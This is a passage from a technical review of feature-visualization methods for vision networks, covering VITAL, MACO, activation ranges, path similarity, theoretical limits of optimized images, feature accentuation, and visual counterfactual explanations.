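In a smaller study, 42 people used the images to predict a unit's response to new pictures, a format taken from earlier research. For four classes on ResNet50, they were right 100% of the time with both VITAL and DeepInversion, 93% with MACO and 90% with the Fourier baseline. For nine inner units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the baseline. These gaps are much smaller than those in the ratings, so people could apparently get useful information from images they would have rated poorly.

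### Does the image show the unit or the photographs?

The main objection to VITAL is that its loss uses real photographs. The problem is clearest in class images, where the default loss contains neither the class logit nor relevance scores, so the class affects the image only through the labels on the 50 photographs. If most tiger photographs contain grass and the network detects grass, the image is likely to contain grass, even if the classifier doesn't use grass to recognize tigers. Olah and colleagues preferred optimization to collections of photographs in order to avoid this problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* lists VITAL among the methods whose hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases.

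The realism scores partly measure what VITAL optimizes. For ResNet50, VITAL matches activations in the last block, and FID then compares features computed from that block. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but argue that the gap to other methods is substantial. They also point to CLIP and the user studies, which play no part in the optimization. The appendix supports them on realism. Images made from ViT-L/16 scored 128 on ResNet50's features, which VITAL had not matched when making them, against 372 for MACO (lower is better). VITAL's images do resemble photographs more, but none of these tests measures faithfulness, and neither did the scores in the MACO paper.

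The appendix reports tests on ResNet50 with different reference images. CLIP recognized 61.6% of VITAL's images when the references came from the ImageNet test set, down from 66.6%, so the method doesn't depend on images the network has trained on. The figure was 57.6% with five references and 65.7% with 100, so 50 seem to be enough. VITAL also worked on a network trained on CIFAR-10, where CLIP recognized 78.3% of VITAL's images and 85.5% of real ones.

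In one check, Görgün and colleagues mixed photographs from other classes into the references. With 5, 10 and 20 such photographs, CLIP's recognition of the generated images fell to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while ResNet50 still assigned at least 99.8% of them to the intended class. Görgün and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, since the images remained better than those of earlier methods. But it also supports the objection, because the network was the same in every run and the loss of quality therefore came entirely from the photographs. That loss could not be detected from the network's own accuracy.

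For inner units, the relevance scores tie the image more closely to the network. The team tested 90 units on ResNet50 by comparing each unit's response to optimized images with its response to the 50 photographs that activate it most. The score is the chance that a random optimized image activates the unit more than a random photograph from those 50. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier baseline and 0.26 for MACO, so VITAL's images activate a unit about as strongly as those photographs do. The other two methods try to maximize the activation but scored lower, perhaps again because they optimize crops and the test uses whole images.

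When a unit responds to several unrelated things, VITAL can show them in separate images. Görgün and colleagues group the photograph patches that activate the unit and make one image per group. For channel 1524, which MACO shows as a mixture, this gives a submarine, a lotion bottle and a bulbul (a songbird). The separation comes from grouping the patches, and would also be visible in the patches themselves.

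One could test faithfulness directly by adding a small logo to every reference photograph and checking that it has no effect on the unit. If the logo appeared in the optimized image, the image would be showing features of the reference photographs that don't affect the unit. Using relevance scores should remove the logo, provided that LRP assigns relevance correctly.

All published results for inner units come from ResNet50. LRP needs special rules for attention, and Görgün and colleagues leave a version for transformers to future work. On ViTs, VITAL has so far produced only class images, without relevance scores. On ViT-L/32, some classes, such as "scorpion" and "water snake", are not clearly visible.

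## Do optimized images activate a network as natural images do?

VITAL matches the activations of photographs because activation maximization often produces activations that photographs don't. The target unit may reach values far above any it reaches on real images, or the layers before it may respond in ways they don't respond to real images. An image that avoids both problems can still mislead, because a unit may behave differently at its strongest response than it does on most photographs. Researchers have studied these three problems separately, and mostly in convolutional networks.

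### How far the target unit leaves its natural range

A unit's natural range is the span of values it takes on real images. Two simple ratios measure how far an optimized image x* goes beyond it:

r_max = f(x*) / (largest value of f on a set of photographs),

r₉₉ = f(x*) / (99th percentile of f on the same photographs).

Suppose a unit's largest value on 10,000 photographs is 12, its 99th percentile is 6, and an optimized image gives 30. Then r_max is 2.5 and r₉₉ is 5. With a million photographs, the largest value might rise to 20, which would lower r_max to 1.5, while the 99th percentile would stay near 6. So r₉₉ depends less on the number of photographs, but a value slightly above 1 means little, since one photograph in a hundred reaches the 99th percentile.

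Both ratios require a meaningful zero. A neuron's activation after a ReLU has one, but a logit can be negative, so it is better to first subtract the unit's median on photographs from all the values.

The result also depends on how one summarizes a channel's values across positions. In the earlier example of a channel for dogs' eyes, the tiled image's highest value matches the photograph's, so it is within the natural range by that measure. But its average is about three times too high (9 against 2.8). Repetition alone can therefore push a channel out of its natural range on one measure and not on the other.

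*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) compared optimized images with strongly activating photographs for 45 channels of InceptionV1. The optimized images almost always produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did.

The same paper reports that stopping the optimization once the activation reaches the level of the photographs made the images worse. They had much less colour contrast, looked no more like photographs and showed hardly any meaningful features. An image can thus activate a unit as strongly as a photograph does and still contain almost nothing that a person would recognize.

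The size of the gap varies. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that it was smaller in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, where some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its optimized image did. In the VITAL experiments, images from the Fourier baseline with MACO's settings usually activated ResNet50's units less than their top photographs did, so the optimization method seems to matter as much as the network.

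Comparisons between methods should therefore report activations as well as realism. The tests of MACO's components showed a trade-off between the two, so a method can look better just because its images activate the unit less strongly. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* controls for this by tuning every method so that its images activate a feature about as strongly as the feature's top four photographs do.

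### A face region predicted from a video transformer

Bladon and Bent provide one of the few comparisons of this kind on a transformer. Their target is a predicted brain response. V-JEPA 2, a ViT-G model trained on video, processes the image, and a second model called TRIBE v2 uses features from two of its layers to predict activity at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. With both models frozen, they solved

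maximize (average response in the region) − (average response elsewhere) − λ‖S‖²,

where S holds the image's frequency components and λ is 0.001. They subtracted the response elsewhere because maximizing one region alone tended to activate many regions at once. Each run took 3,000 steps, and they repeated it from five starting points for each of seven regions.

For the face region, the optimized image had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face, and −0.020 for random noise. The response to the optimized image was about 4.2 times the response to the photograph, or 3.6 times after subtracting the noise response from both.

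This is weak evidence that the optimized image lies outside the natural range, because the comparison is between the best of five optimizations and a single portrait. A large collection of faces might include some that score much higher. Bladon and Bent present the portrait only as a rough indication of scale. It was also a still image repeated as video frames, which is slightly unusual input for a model trained on moving clips.

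They interpret the image as an adversarial "super-stimulus", a pattern that exceeds anything natural. But an image that produces very high activation can still be meaningful. This one contains recognizable facial features, and the results for other regions also fit what neuroscientists know. From V1 to V4, four successive stages of visual processing, the patterns become larger and more organized. The images for a motion-sensitive area show streaks like those in a photograph of something moving fast, although the optimizer could only produce still pictures. The images for a region that responds to places are harder to interpret because they contain parallel lines that don't obviously depict a scene.

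A higher activation doesn't make an optimized image easier to interpret either. Among the five results for faces, the one with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by eye. This gives readers a clearer image but favours whatever the researcher expected to see.

The image optimized for V3 had a higher predicted response in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179). The image may show what V4 responds to, or V4 may simply have larger responses in general. Scaling each response to its region's own range, by dividing it by that region's 99th percentile on photographs, would help decide between these explanations.

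These measurements concern the combined output of two models, so they don't show whether neurons inside V-JEPA 2 activated outside their natural range. The CLIP experiment by Freiberger and colleagues, in which an optimized image matched ten painting titles better than the paintings did, has the same limit. No published study seems to have compared how individual neurons or SAE features inside a ViT respond to optimized images and to a large set of photographs.

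### Path similarity in InceptionV1

Suppose an optimized image for "cat" gives the cat logit a perfectly ordinary value. It could still get there through combinations of earlier activations that no cat photograph causes. To test for this, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that two images cause in each layer. If aₗ(x) lists all the activations in layer l for image x, the similarity of two images is

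sₗ(x, x′) = ρ(aₗ(x), aₗ(x′)),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each value by its rank before computing the correlation, so the lists (8, 3, 1) and (80, 30, 10) have a similarity of 1. An image could therefore activate every unit ten times too strongly and still do perfectly on this test, which is why path similarity can't replace a check of the natural range.

Raw correlations are hard to interpret, because any two images have something in common in some layers. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used photographs to set two reference levels. S_same is the average similarity of two photographs from the same class, and S_diff is the average for photographs from different classes. If S_opt is the average similarity between optimized images and photographs of the class they represent, the normalized score is

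Pₗ = (S_opt − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff).

A score of 1 means the optimized images resemble cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means the optimized images resemble cat photographs no more than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas do. For example, if S_same is 0.40, S_diff is 0.30 and S_opt is 0.32, the score is 0.2.

The team tested images optimized for the logits of InceptionV1, because it is clear which photographs a class logit should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, made ten images for each and left out photographs that the network misclassified. Comparing every possible pair of photographs across the network's 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample.

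The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation gave the same overall result.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from a photograph in its low-level features. But the scores stay low in layers that Olah and colleagues had described as detecting parts of objects, where a good image of a cat should have something in common with real cats. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

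That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports. The correlation gives equal weight to every activation in a layer, including the many that have little effect on the cat logit. An optimized image might activate the ear and fur detectors as a natural image does, while its strange colours and empty background change the other activations. Weighting the activations by their relevance to the logit, as VITAL does for inner units, would show whether the difference affects the parts of the network that recognize cats.

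Position may also affect the score. The lists record where in the image each activation occurs, and photographers tend to put the subject near the centre. An image with eyes and paws scattered over the frame would therefore score lower even if it activated the right channels. To test this, one could average each channel over all positions before computing the correlation and see how much the score rises.

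### Is an unusual image enough to explain the low scores?

A reviewer asked whether the optimized images scored badly only because they differ from the network's training images. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues computed new reference levels from two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes.

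Photographs of the same NINCO class were still much more similar to each other than optimized images were to photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. The team concludes that an ordinary shift away from the training data can't explain the low scores, though a much larger shift might.

However, both images in each of these pairs came from the same dataset, whereas comparing an optimized image with a photograph pairs an unusual image with an ordinary one. A closer control would pair photographs of cats with drawings or paintings of cats. If those pairs also scored near 0 in the early layers, a low score would be normal for any picture that isn't a photograph, including ones that people and networks recognize easily.

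Path similarity can expose a bad method, but a high score doesn't establish that a method is faithful. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its optimized image shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The image would pass the test but mislead viewers about what the unit responds to. VITAL would probably also score well, because its loss directly rewards activations like those of photographs. Altered photographs from *Feature Accentuation* also follow paths close to those of natural images, but this is less surprising because they start as photographs.

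Geirhos and colleagues studied path similarity only for class logits in InceptionV1, and they say other networks might give different results. No published study seems to have applied the test to optimized images from a vision transformer. This is a significant gap because most newer methods are intended for transformers.

If the test were adapted to ViTs, cosine similarity would be a better measure than rank correlation for the residual stream. Rank correlation depends on the stream's axes, which are partly arbitrary, while cosine similarity stays the same when every token's vector is rotated in the same way. Rank correlation would still suit the feed-forward neurons. The position codes that a ViT adds to its tokens would make the activations for any two images more similar, but subtracting the different-class level should largely correct for this.

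### What a maximum implies about other images

Even if the optimizer finds a unit's true maximum, a user still wants to know how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues asked how much of this the user can infer from the extremes alone. In their theorems, the user receives the images that activate a unit most and least, along with both activations, and must predict the activation for any other image.

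Take an image with a single pixel, whose brightness x lies between 0 and 1. Here are two possible units, adapted from the proof:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

| Brightness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A black pixel gives both units their minimum of 0, and a white pixel gives both their maximum of 1. On a mid-grey pixel, f₁ is fully off and f₂ is fully on. A user who sees only the black and white pixels can't tell the units apart, and whatever value they predict for grey will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Each function has a flat part where other pixels tie for the extreme value. A very slight slope there would remove the ties and leave the problem unchanged.)

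The main theorem generalizes this. For any unit and any method of prediction, there is another unit with the same two images and the same two activations for which the largest error is at least

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

The optimized images can't guarantee a better prediction of a new image's activation than always guessing the midpoint between the maximum and minimum, a guess that ignores what the optimized images show. A second theorem shows that they can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

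These results hold even if the user knows that the unit is part of a neural network, that the network was trained to minimize its average error, or that the activation only rises as the pixels get brighter. The table shows which further assumptions would help.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the extremes predict an activation to any chosen accuracy? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
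|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It is made of linear pieces, or is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The one-pixel example shows how a limit on the rate of change can help. The two extremes are 1 apart, and their activations also differ by 1. If the user knew that the slope never exceeds 1, the unit would have to be f(x) = x. If slopes of up to 2 are possible, both f₁ and f₂ remain candidates. Adversarial examples show that an ordinary image model's response can change greatly after a small change to the image, so a realistic limit for such models would be too high to be useful. Training a network to resist adversarial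 examples tends to lower the rate of change, but doesn't by itself guarantee a limit.

It may seem surprising that a linear unit with two pixels is already too complex. Consider

g₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and g₂ = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9.

The functions g₁ and g₂ both have a maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and a minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. When both pixels are white, g₁ is 0.9 and g₂ is 0.1. The optimized image shows which way to change each pixel to increase the function, but not how much each pixel affects it.

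A penalty can supply the missing information in this case. For a linear unit with weights w, maximizing w·x − λ‖x‖² gives x = w/(2λ), provided this image stays within the allowed pixel values, so each pixel's brightness is proportional to its weight. Geirhos and colleagues mention regularization as a way to make optimized images reliable for linear units, though units in deep networks are far from linear.

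### How much weight the theorems deserve

The theorems concern the largest error over all possible images, most of which look like noise, while a user mainly cares about photographs. They also don't show how often training produces two units that have the same extremes but behave differently elsewhere, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. They point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

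The same argument applies to photographs, because two units can share the same five or ten most activating photographs and still behave differently on the rest. The theorems are therefore a reason not to infer too much from extremes of any kind, not just from optimized images. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a model can modify it so that its optimized images are misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

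If simpler functions are easier to understand from their maxima, then units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to interpret. The team tested this consequence of the theory on 84 units of InceptionV1. They started from each unit's top 20 photographs, ran 512 steps of gradient ascent and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradients turned less at the beginning were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. A second measure of linearity, how far the whole optimization path strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to interpretability (0.02). The team calls the evidence preliminary, and it is too mixed to support choosing units by their linearity.

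### What units do on ordinary photographs

Experiments can partly answer whether real networks resemble the worst case. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every photograph in the ImageNet validation set. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each one activated the channel.

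| Photographs, from the highest activation down | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.258% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.52% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 photographs has nearly nine times the effect of an average one, but there are so few of them that they contribute almost nothing to the total. High activations matter more in the last stage of the network, where the top 10% of photographs account for 39.4% of the effect.

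The method may exaggerate the importance of ordinary photographs because later layers have adapted to a channel's usual level of activity, and setting the channel to zero removes that level on every image. Replacing each activation with the channel's average would better test how much the channel's variation matters on ordinary photographs.

Some units also respond to different things at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng found a channel in the last stage that responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. An optimized image would most likely show the snow. Another channel responded to birds at every level, though the kind of bird varied, so its strongest activations would be a fair guide to the general subject.

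The "Ghana" neuron in CLIP follows the same pattern as the snow channel, and so does a DINOv3 feature that *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* examines. At low activations, images generated for the DINOv3 feature show green surfaces with markings like the lines of a tennis court. At high activations, they show a tennis ball in more varied surroundings. Here the two responses are clearly related, so describing the feature as responding to tennis balls is incomplete but not false.

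*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which automatically describes neurons in words, reports a similar drift in two ResNets. The descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of photographs well, but even for the most interpretable neurons, samples from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. Part of this is unavoidable because each ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the validation set, so even a perfect detector for one class would run out of correct photographs long before the top 1%.

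For transformers, the best evidence on ordinary activations comes from Oikarinen and Weng, who tried to describe a neuron's whole range of activations. They express each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To predict the neuron's activation on a new photograph, they use a separate image-text model to estimate how likely each concept is to be present, then compute the weighted sum. On feed-forward neurons in the last block of ViT-B/16, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with the true activations, compared with 0.17 for descriptions from CLIP-Dissect, which are based on the top photographs. On ViT-L/32 the figures were 0.22 and 0.05.

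Some of this improvement must come from using several concepts instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking beyond the top photographs. Even the better descriptions leave most of the variation unexplained, especially in the larger ViT. Nobody appears to have run the same test with descriptions of optimized images, which would directly measure how much we can learn from those images about a ViT neuron's behaviour on natural ones.

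## Starting from a real photograph: feature accentuation

An image optimized from noise can show what activates a unit most strongly, but this may have little to do with why a particular photograph activates it. Suppose a classifier labels a barber shop as a truck. An optimized image of a truck doesn't explain the mistake, and a heat map of the photograph shows where the evidence for "truck" was but not what it was. *Feature Accentuation*, by Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, introduces a method for such cases. The optimization starts from the photograph, called the seed image, and exaggerates whatever in it activates the unit.

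Earlier attempts to do this with ordinary networks covered the whole picture in unnatural patterns, as in DeepDream, unless a constraint kept the picture close to the seed image. The changes were then too faint to see, as in an adversarial example. Hamblin and colleagues avoided both problems mainly by changing how they measured closeness.

### Measuring closeness in an early layer

Let x₀ be the seed image, x the optimized image, f(x) the unit's activation and h(x) the list of activations in an early layer. The task is to

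maximize the average of f(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖ over random transformations τ.

The first term is ordinary activation maximization. The second penalizes changes to the early activations, with weight λ. As in the Fourier baseline, the optimizer adjusts the image's frequency components, but this method initializes them from the photograph.

Most earlier methods measured the distance between the two images in pixels. Hamblin and colleagues use three grey images to show the problem with this. Say each has 100 pixels. One has a brightness of 0.50 everywhere, another has 0.52 everywhere, and the third alternates between the two values in stripes. The distance between the plain images is 0.20, while the striped image is only 0.14 from either of them. Yet a person can see the stripes and can't tell the plain images apart. A pixel penalty therefore penalizes faint patterns too little, and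 in the team's tests such patterns appeared all over the background. A penalty on activations in the network's early layers discourages these patterns, because those layers contain edge detectors, which respond to stripes much as people do.

A late layer has the opposite weakness, because its activations stay nearly the same under many changes to a picture and the penalty does nothing to prevent those changes. With a penalty on a late layer, the optimizer distorted the photograph and added things that weren't in it. The team mostly used mixed3a, a fairly early layer of InceptionV1.

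The same transformation τ appears in both halves of the penalty because the program crops the two images in the same place. An unchanged photograph therefore has a penalty of exactly zero. If the program cropped only the optimized image, the penalty would mostly measure the effect of cropping and would be large even for an unchanged photograph.

Each step averages over 16 random transformations. These use crops and noise, as in MACO, though the noise turned out to be optional. The crops can come from anywhere in the picture, whereas MACO's favour the centre. Small crops made the added detail crisper, but using only small crops produced tiny hallucinated objects throughout the picture, so the team mixed crop sizes from 5% to 99%.

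A run takes only 100 steps. A learning rate that works well when starting from noise can be too high here, because the first few steps may move the image so far from the photograph that later steps never bring it back.

If λ is too low, the penalty has no visible effect, and if it is too high, the photograph doesn't visibly change. Hamblin and colleagues tested values of λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ on 50 photographs, using InceptionV1 and VGG11. The useful range differed between the networks but hardly varied between photographs, so a user can set λ once for each layer of a network.

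### An iguana that could become a school bus

One of the team's main examples is a photograph of an iguana, which activates the logits of several classes in InceptionV1. Optimizing for each class separately gives a set of altered iguanas. For "terrapin", a kind of turtle, a very low λ lets the optimizer redraw much of the picture, and a very high λ leaves the iguana as it was. At values in between, the iguana gradually takes on features of a terrapin. Because the altered picture still matches the original in most places, a viewer can see which parts of the iguana the optimizer used.

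Accentuation can change parts of a picture where the feature was absent, so the changes don't prove that the features of a terrapin were already there. The team showed this by accentuating the iguana for the classes whose logits it activated least. One of these was "school bus", and the optimizer still changed the picture substantially. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the original photograph, when it had not. A viewer could also wrongly take an unchanged picture as evidence that a feature is absent. A photograph that already shows a feature perfectly won't change at all, because no small change would raise the activation.

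To prevent such mistakes, Hamblin and colleagues combine the altered picture with an attribution map, a heat map of how much each region of the photograph contributes to the unit. Programs usually scale each map by its own highest value, so even a photograph without a trace of a bus gets a bright spot somewhere. The team instead pools the attribution values from many photographs and picks two percentiles, a and b. A region with the value u then gets the opacity

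0 if u ≤ a, (u − a)/(b − a) if a < u < b, and 1 if u ≥ b.

Suppose a is 2 and b is 10. A region with a value of 6 is half visible. If no part of the iguana exceeds 1 for "school bus", the mask hides the whole accentuation, which is the right result.

The mask is only as reliable as the attribution map. The team leaves the choice of attribution method open and cites several papers on the faults of existing methods. They also don't measure how often the mask hides features that were absent from the photograph, or how often it hides features that were present.

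For misclassified photographs, they made the masks with Grad-CAM, a common attribution method. Accentuating the barber shop photograph for "truck" suggests that the network mistook a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. The network labelled another photograph, of archery, as a chainsaw. The arrows' orange tips resemble a chainsaw's handle, and their grey shafts resemble its blade.

These explanations are plausible, but the optimizer was changing the image to look more like a truck, and it might have used the curtain because that was the easiest thing to turn into one. Covering the curtain and checking whether the truck logit falls would test the explanation directly. Another option is to reverse the sign of the first term, so that the optimizer suppresses the unit. This helps because the optimizer can easily add a bus to a photograph of an iguana, but it can't remove a bus that isn't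 there. If suppressing "truck" mainly changed the curtain, that would be better evidence than seeing the curtain turn into a truck. It would not be conclusive, since the optimizer can also lower a logit by adding something that inhibits it.

The team checked that the pictures depend on what the network has learned. They accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, for four bird classes while randomizing the weights of more and more of the network's layers. The changes to the photograph first drifted towards seemingly random targets and then disappeared. The disappearance is weaker evidence than the drift because the team kept λ at 0.1 throughout, even though the right value differs between networks.

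### More like the class than real photographs are

Ordinary optimized images had done badly on the path-similarity test. Hamblin and colleagues repeated it with accentuated photographs. They took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and accentuated each for its own class, using five values of λ. They correlated each result with the photographs of its class, excluding its own seed image.

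With a moderate λ, the accentuated images resembled the photographs of a class more than those photographs resembled one another. The team calls these images "super-natural". With λ at zero, the similarity fell towards the level of ordinary optimized images.

Starting from photographs can explain a normal level of similarity but not a surplus. Exaggeration alone could produce one. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part common to its class and an independent part of its own, with equal variances. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If we double the common part in one of them, its correlation with the others rises to

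2/√(5 × 2) ≈ 0.63.

A caricature of the class would therefore score higher than a real photograph.

This exaggeration is useful for seeing what a class has in common, and the result shows that the optimizer exaggerated something real photographs share. But the method is supposed to explain why one particular photograph activates a unit, and moving towards the typical member of the class can be a drawback because the photograph's unusual features may be the ones that need explaining. Hamblin and colleagues themselves observe that accentuated images follow paths found in other photographs of the class and don't necessarily stay faithful to the seed image.

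The test also used the easiest cases, in which the photograph already belonged to the target class. It would be more informative to accentuate a photograph of an iguana for "terrapin" and compare the result with photographs of terrapins, or to repeat the test with misclassified photographs.

### A small gain in a human test

Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether accentuated images help people predict a unit's response. They chose 50 units from mixed4e, a middle layer of InceptionV1. For each unit, the "dataset example" was the image crop that activated it most. From the crops with the 1,000 highest activations, they then picked the one whose activations in the layer were least similar to those of the dataset example. This was the crop to be explained, and they accentuated it to make the competing explanation.

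Participants chose which of two new crops would activate the unit more. Both were about equally similar to the unusual crop in the network's representation, but only one activated the unit. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Explanation shown | Mean accuracy | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| Dataset example | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuated image | 58.4% | 22 |

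The paper reports p = .021 for the advantage of accentuated images, but it also reports standard errors of about 5 percentage points. With errors that large, a difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .72).

The two figures are compatible if they refer to different things. The groups had 98, 97 and 98 people. (These add up to 293, although the appendix gives a total of 298.) If 98 people each answer a single question and 58.4% are right, the standard error is

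√(0.584 × 0.416 / 98) ≈ 5.0 points,

which is the printed value, and the same formula reproduces the other two. But if each person answered all 50 questions, the standard error of a group's average is only about 0.7 points. The difference between two groups then has an error of about 1 point, so 2.5 points would give a p-value of roughly .01. People also differ in ability, which would raise it somewhat. The reported p-value therefore fits a test on participants' overall scores, and the printed errors are about seven times too large for the averages beside them.

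The advantage is probably real for these 50 units, but it is small and may not hold for others, since a test on participants' scores does not account for differences between units. In the last column of the table, showing no explanation was best for 17 units, about the number expected if all three conditions were equally good. The team also chose crops that differed as much as possible from the dataset example, which put the dataset example at a disadvantage. That choice is fair for a method meant to explain unusual cases, but the result doesn't show that accentuated images are better in general.

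### Which networks the method works on

The experiments on paths and people used InceptionV1. The team also shows examples from AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, with the penalty on a layer about a quarter of the way through each network. All five are convolutional networks, none of them large by current standards, and the paper includes no transformers.

The loss doesn't require convolutions, so on a ViT, h could be the patch tokens after an early block. But the penalty works well because early convolutional layers respond strongly to faint patterns, and an early ViT block might not respond the same way. In Zhu and Cangelosi's experiments, gradient ascent on ViT-B/16 produced grid patterns, which an early-layer penalty might or might not suppress.

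### Visual counterfactual explanations

Feature accentuation is closely related to visual counterfactual explanations, which are images showing how a photograph would have to change for a classifier to label it differently. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) lists three requirements for such an image: the classifier must assign it to the target class with high probability, it must look realistic, and it must differ from the original as little as possible. Feature accentuation involves much the same optimization problem, but it doesn't aim to change a particular decision, so it also works on inner units.

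Hamblin and colleagues present their pictures as the first high-quality counterfactuals made with ordinary networks, without adversarial training or a generative model. Researchers had thought that making counterfactuals directly in image space required special networks. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) describes resistance to adversarial examples as a necessary condition.

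Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a diffusion model, but the gradients of Swin, a vision transformer, still hardly changed the photographs. They therefore added a second model, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. At each step, their program takes the ResNet's gradient and, if it points too far from Swin's, rotates it until the angle between them is within a set limit. The resulting change is visible and realistic, and still raises Swin's score for the target class.

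However, the visible part may come from the helper. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a test in which the helper supplied meaningful directions even for a random classifier, whose gradients contain no information about the target class. A user could mistake the resulting picture for an explanation of the classifier, even though the classifier had learned nothing.

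Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, also found that the helper influenced the results, and they removed it. For each patch, their program compares the classifier's gradient with the direction in which the diffusion model itself would move to produce the target class, and discards the gradient where the two differ too much. The method gave readable changes for a CLIP ViT-B/32 and for a DINO ViT-S/8 with a linear classifier, so photographs can serve as starting points on transformers if a learned prior restricts the changes. But the filter could hide features that a network should not have learned. If a ViT recognizes a breed of dog by a watermark, the diffusion model probably won't associate the watermark with the breed, so the program would discard that part of the gradient.

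*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) optimizes the inputs of the image generator Stable Diffusion, starting from values that reproduce the photograph. The method can target single neurons, such as one in a ResNet50 that contributes to the class "fiddler crab". Maximizing this neuron's activation made the sand around the crab more prominent, and minimizing it removed the sand. The crab itself barely changed, but the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. An older method that optimized the picture without a generator reached higher activations, but it produced mostly artificial patterns and usually lowered the confidence in the class.

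This is strong evidence that the neuron responds to sand, because the two pictures differ in the expected direction and the class prediction changes with them. It also shows that a learned prior doesn't always hide a network's reliance on the wrong feature. A prior can hide that reliance only if the generator can't draw the feature, and Stable Diffusion can draw sand.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that revealing the features a classifier uses matters more than making the image look realistic. They also point out that a realistic change can exploit a small local quirk of the classifier, just as an adversarial example does. To address these problems, they train a smoother copy of the classifier, follow the copy's gradients, and generate several different counterfactuals for each photograph. In one example,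 a classifier stops labelling a person as blond either when the hair gets darker or when the person gains a beard, and a single counterfactual would have shown only one of these changes.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses a gradient-based mask, to confine changes to the most relevant regions while the image is being generated. Feature accentuation applies its mask afterwards, so the optimizer can still add a bus that the mask then has to hide.

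### Testing the changes on recorded neurons

Neuroscientists have used feature accentuation to test encoding models of the brain, which predict the response of a neuron or brain region to an image as a weighted sum of a network's activations. The weights form a direction in one of the network's layers, so the predicted response can serve as f(x).

In the first study, *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) used an AlexNet to fit encoding models to brain scans of two people. They then accentuated a photograph of several people in a room. Accentuating it for a brain region that responds to faces exaggerated the faces and barely changed the background. Accentuating it for a region that responds to places removed the people and made the walls more prominent. Changes optimized for one person's model also raised or lowered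 the other model's predictions, but nobody in the study viewed the accentuated images in a scanner.

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the predictions on real neurons. They recorded from face-selective areas in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and fitted encoding models to the responses to 800 photographs. One model used an ordinary ResNet-50, and the other used one trained to resist adversarial examples. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

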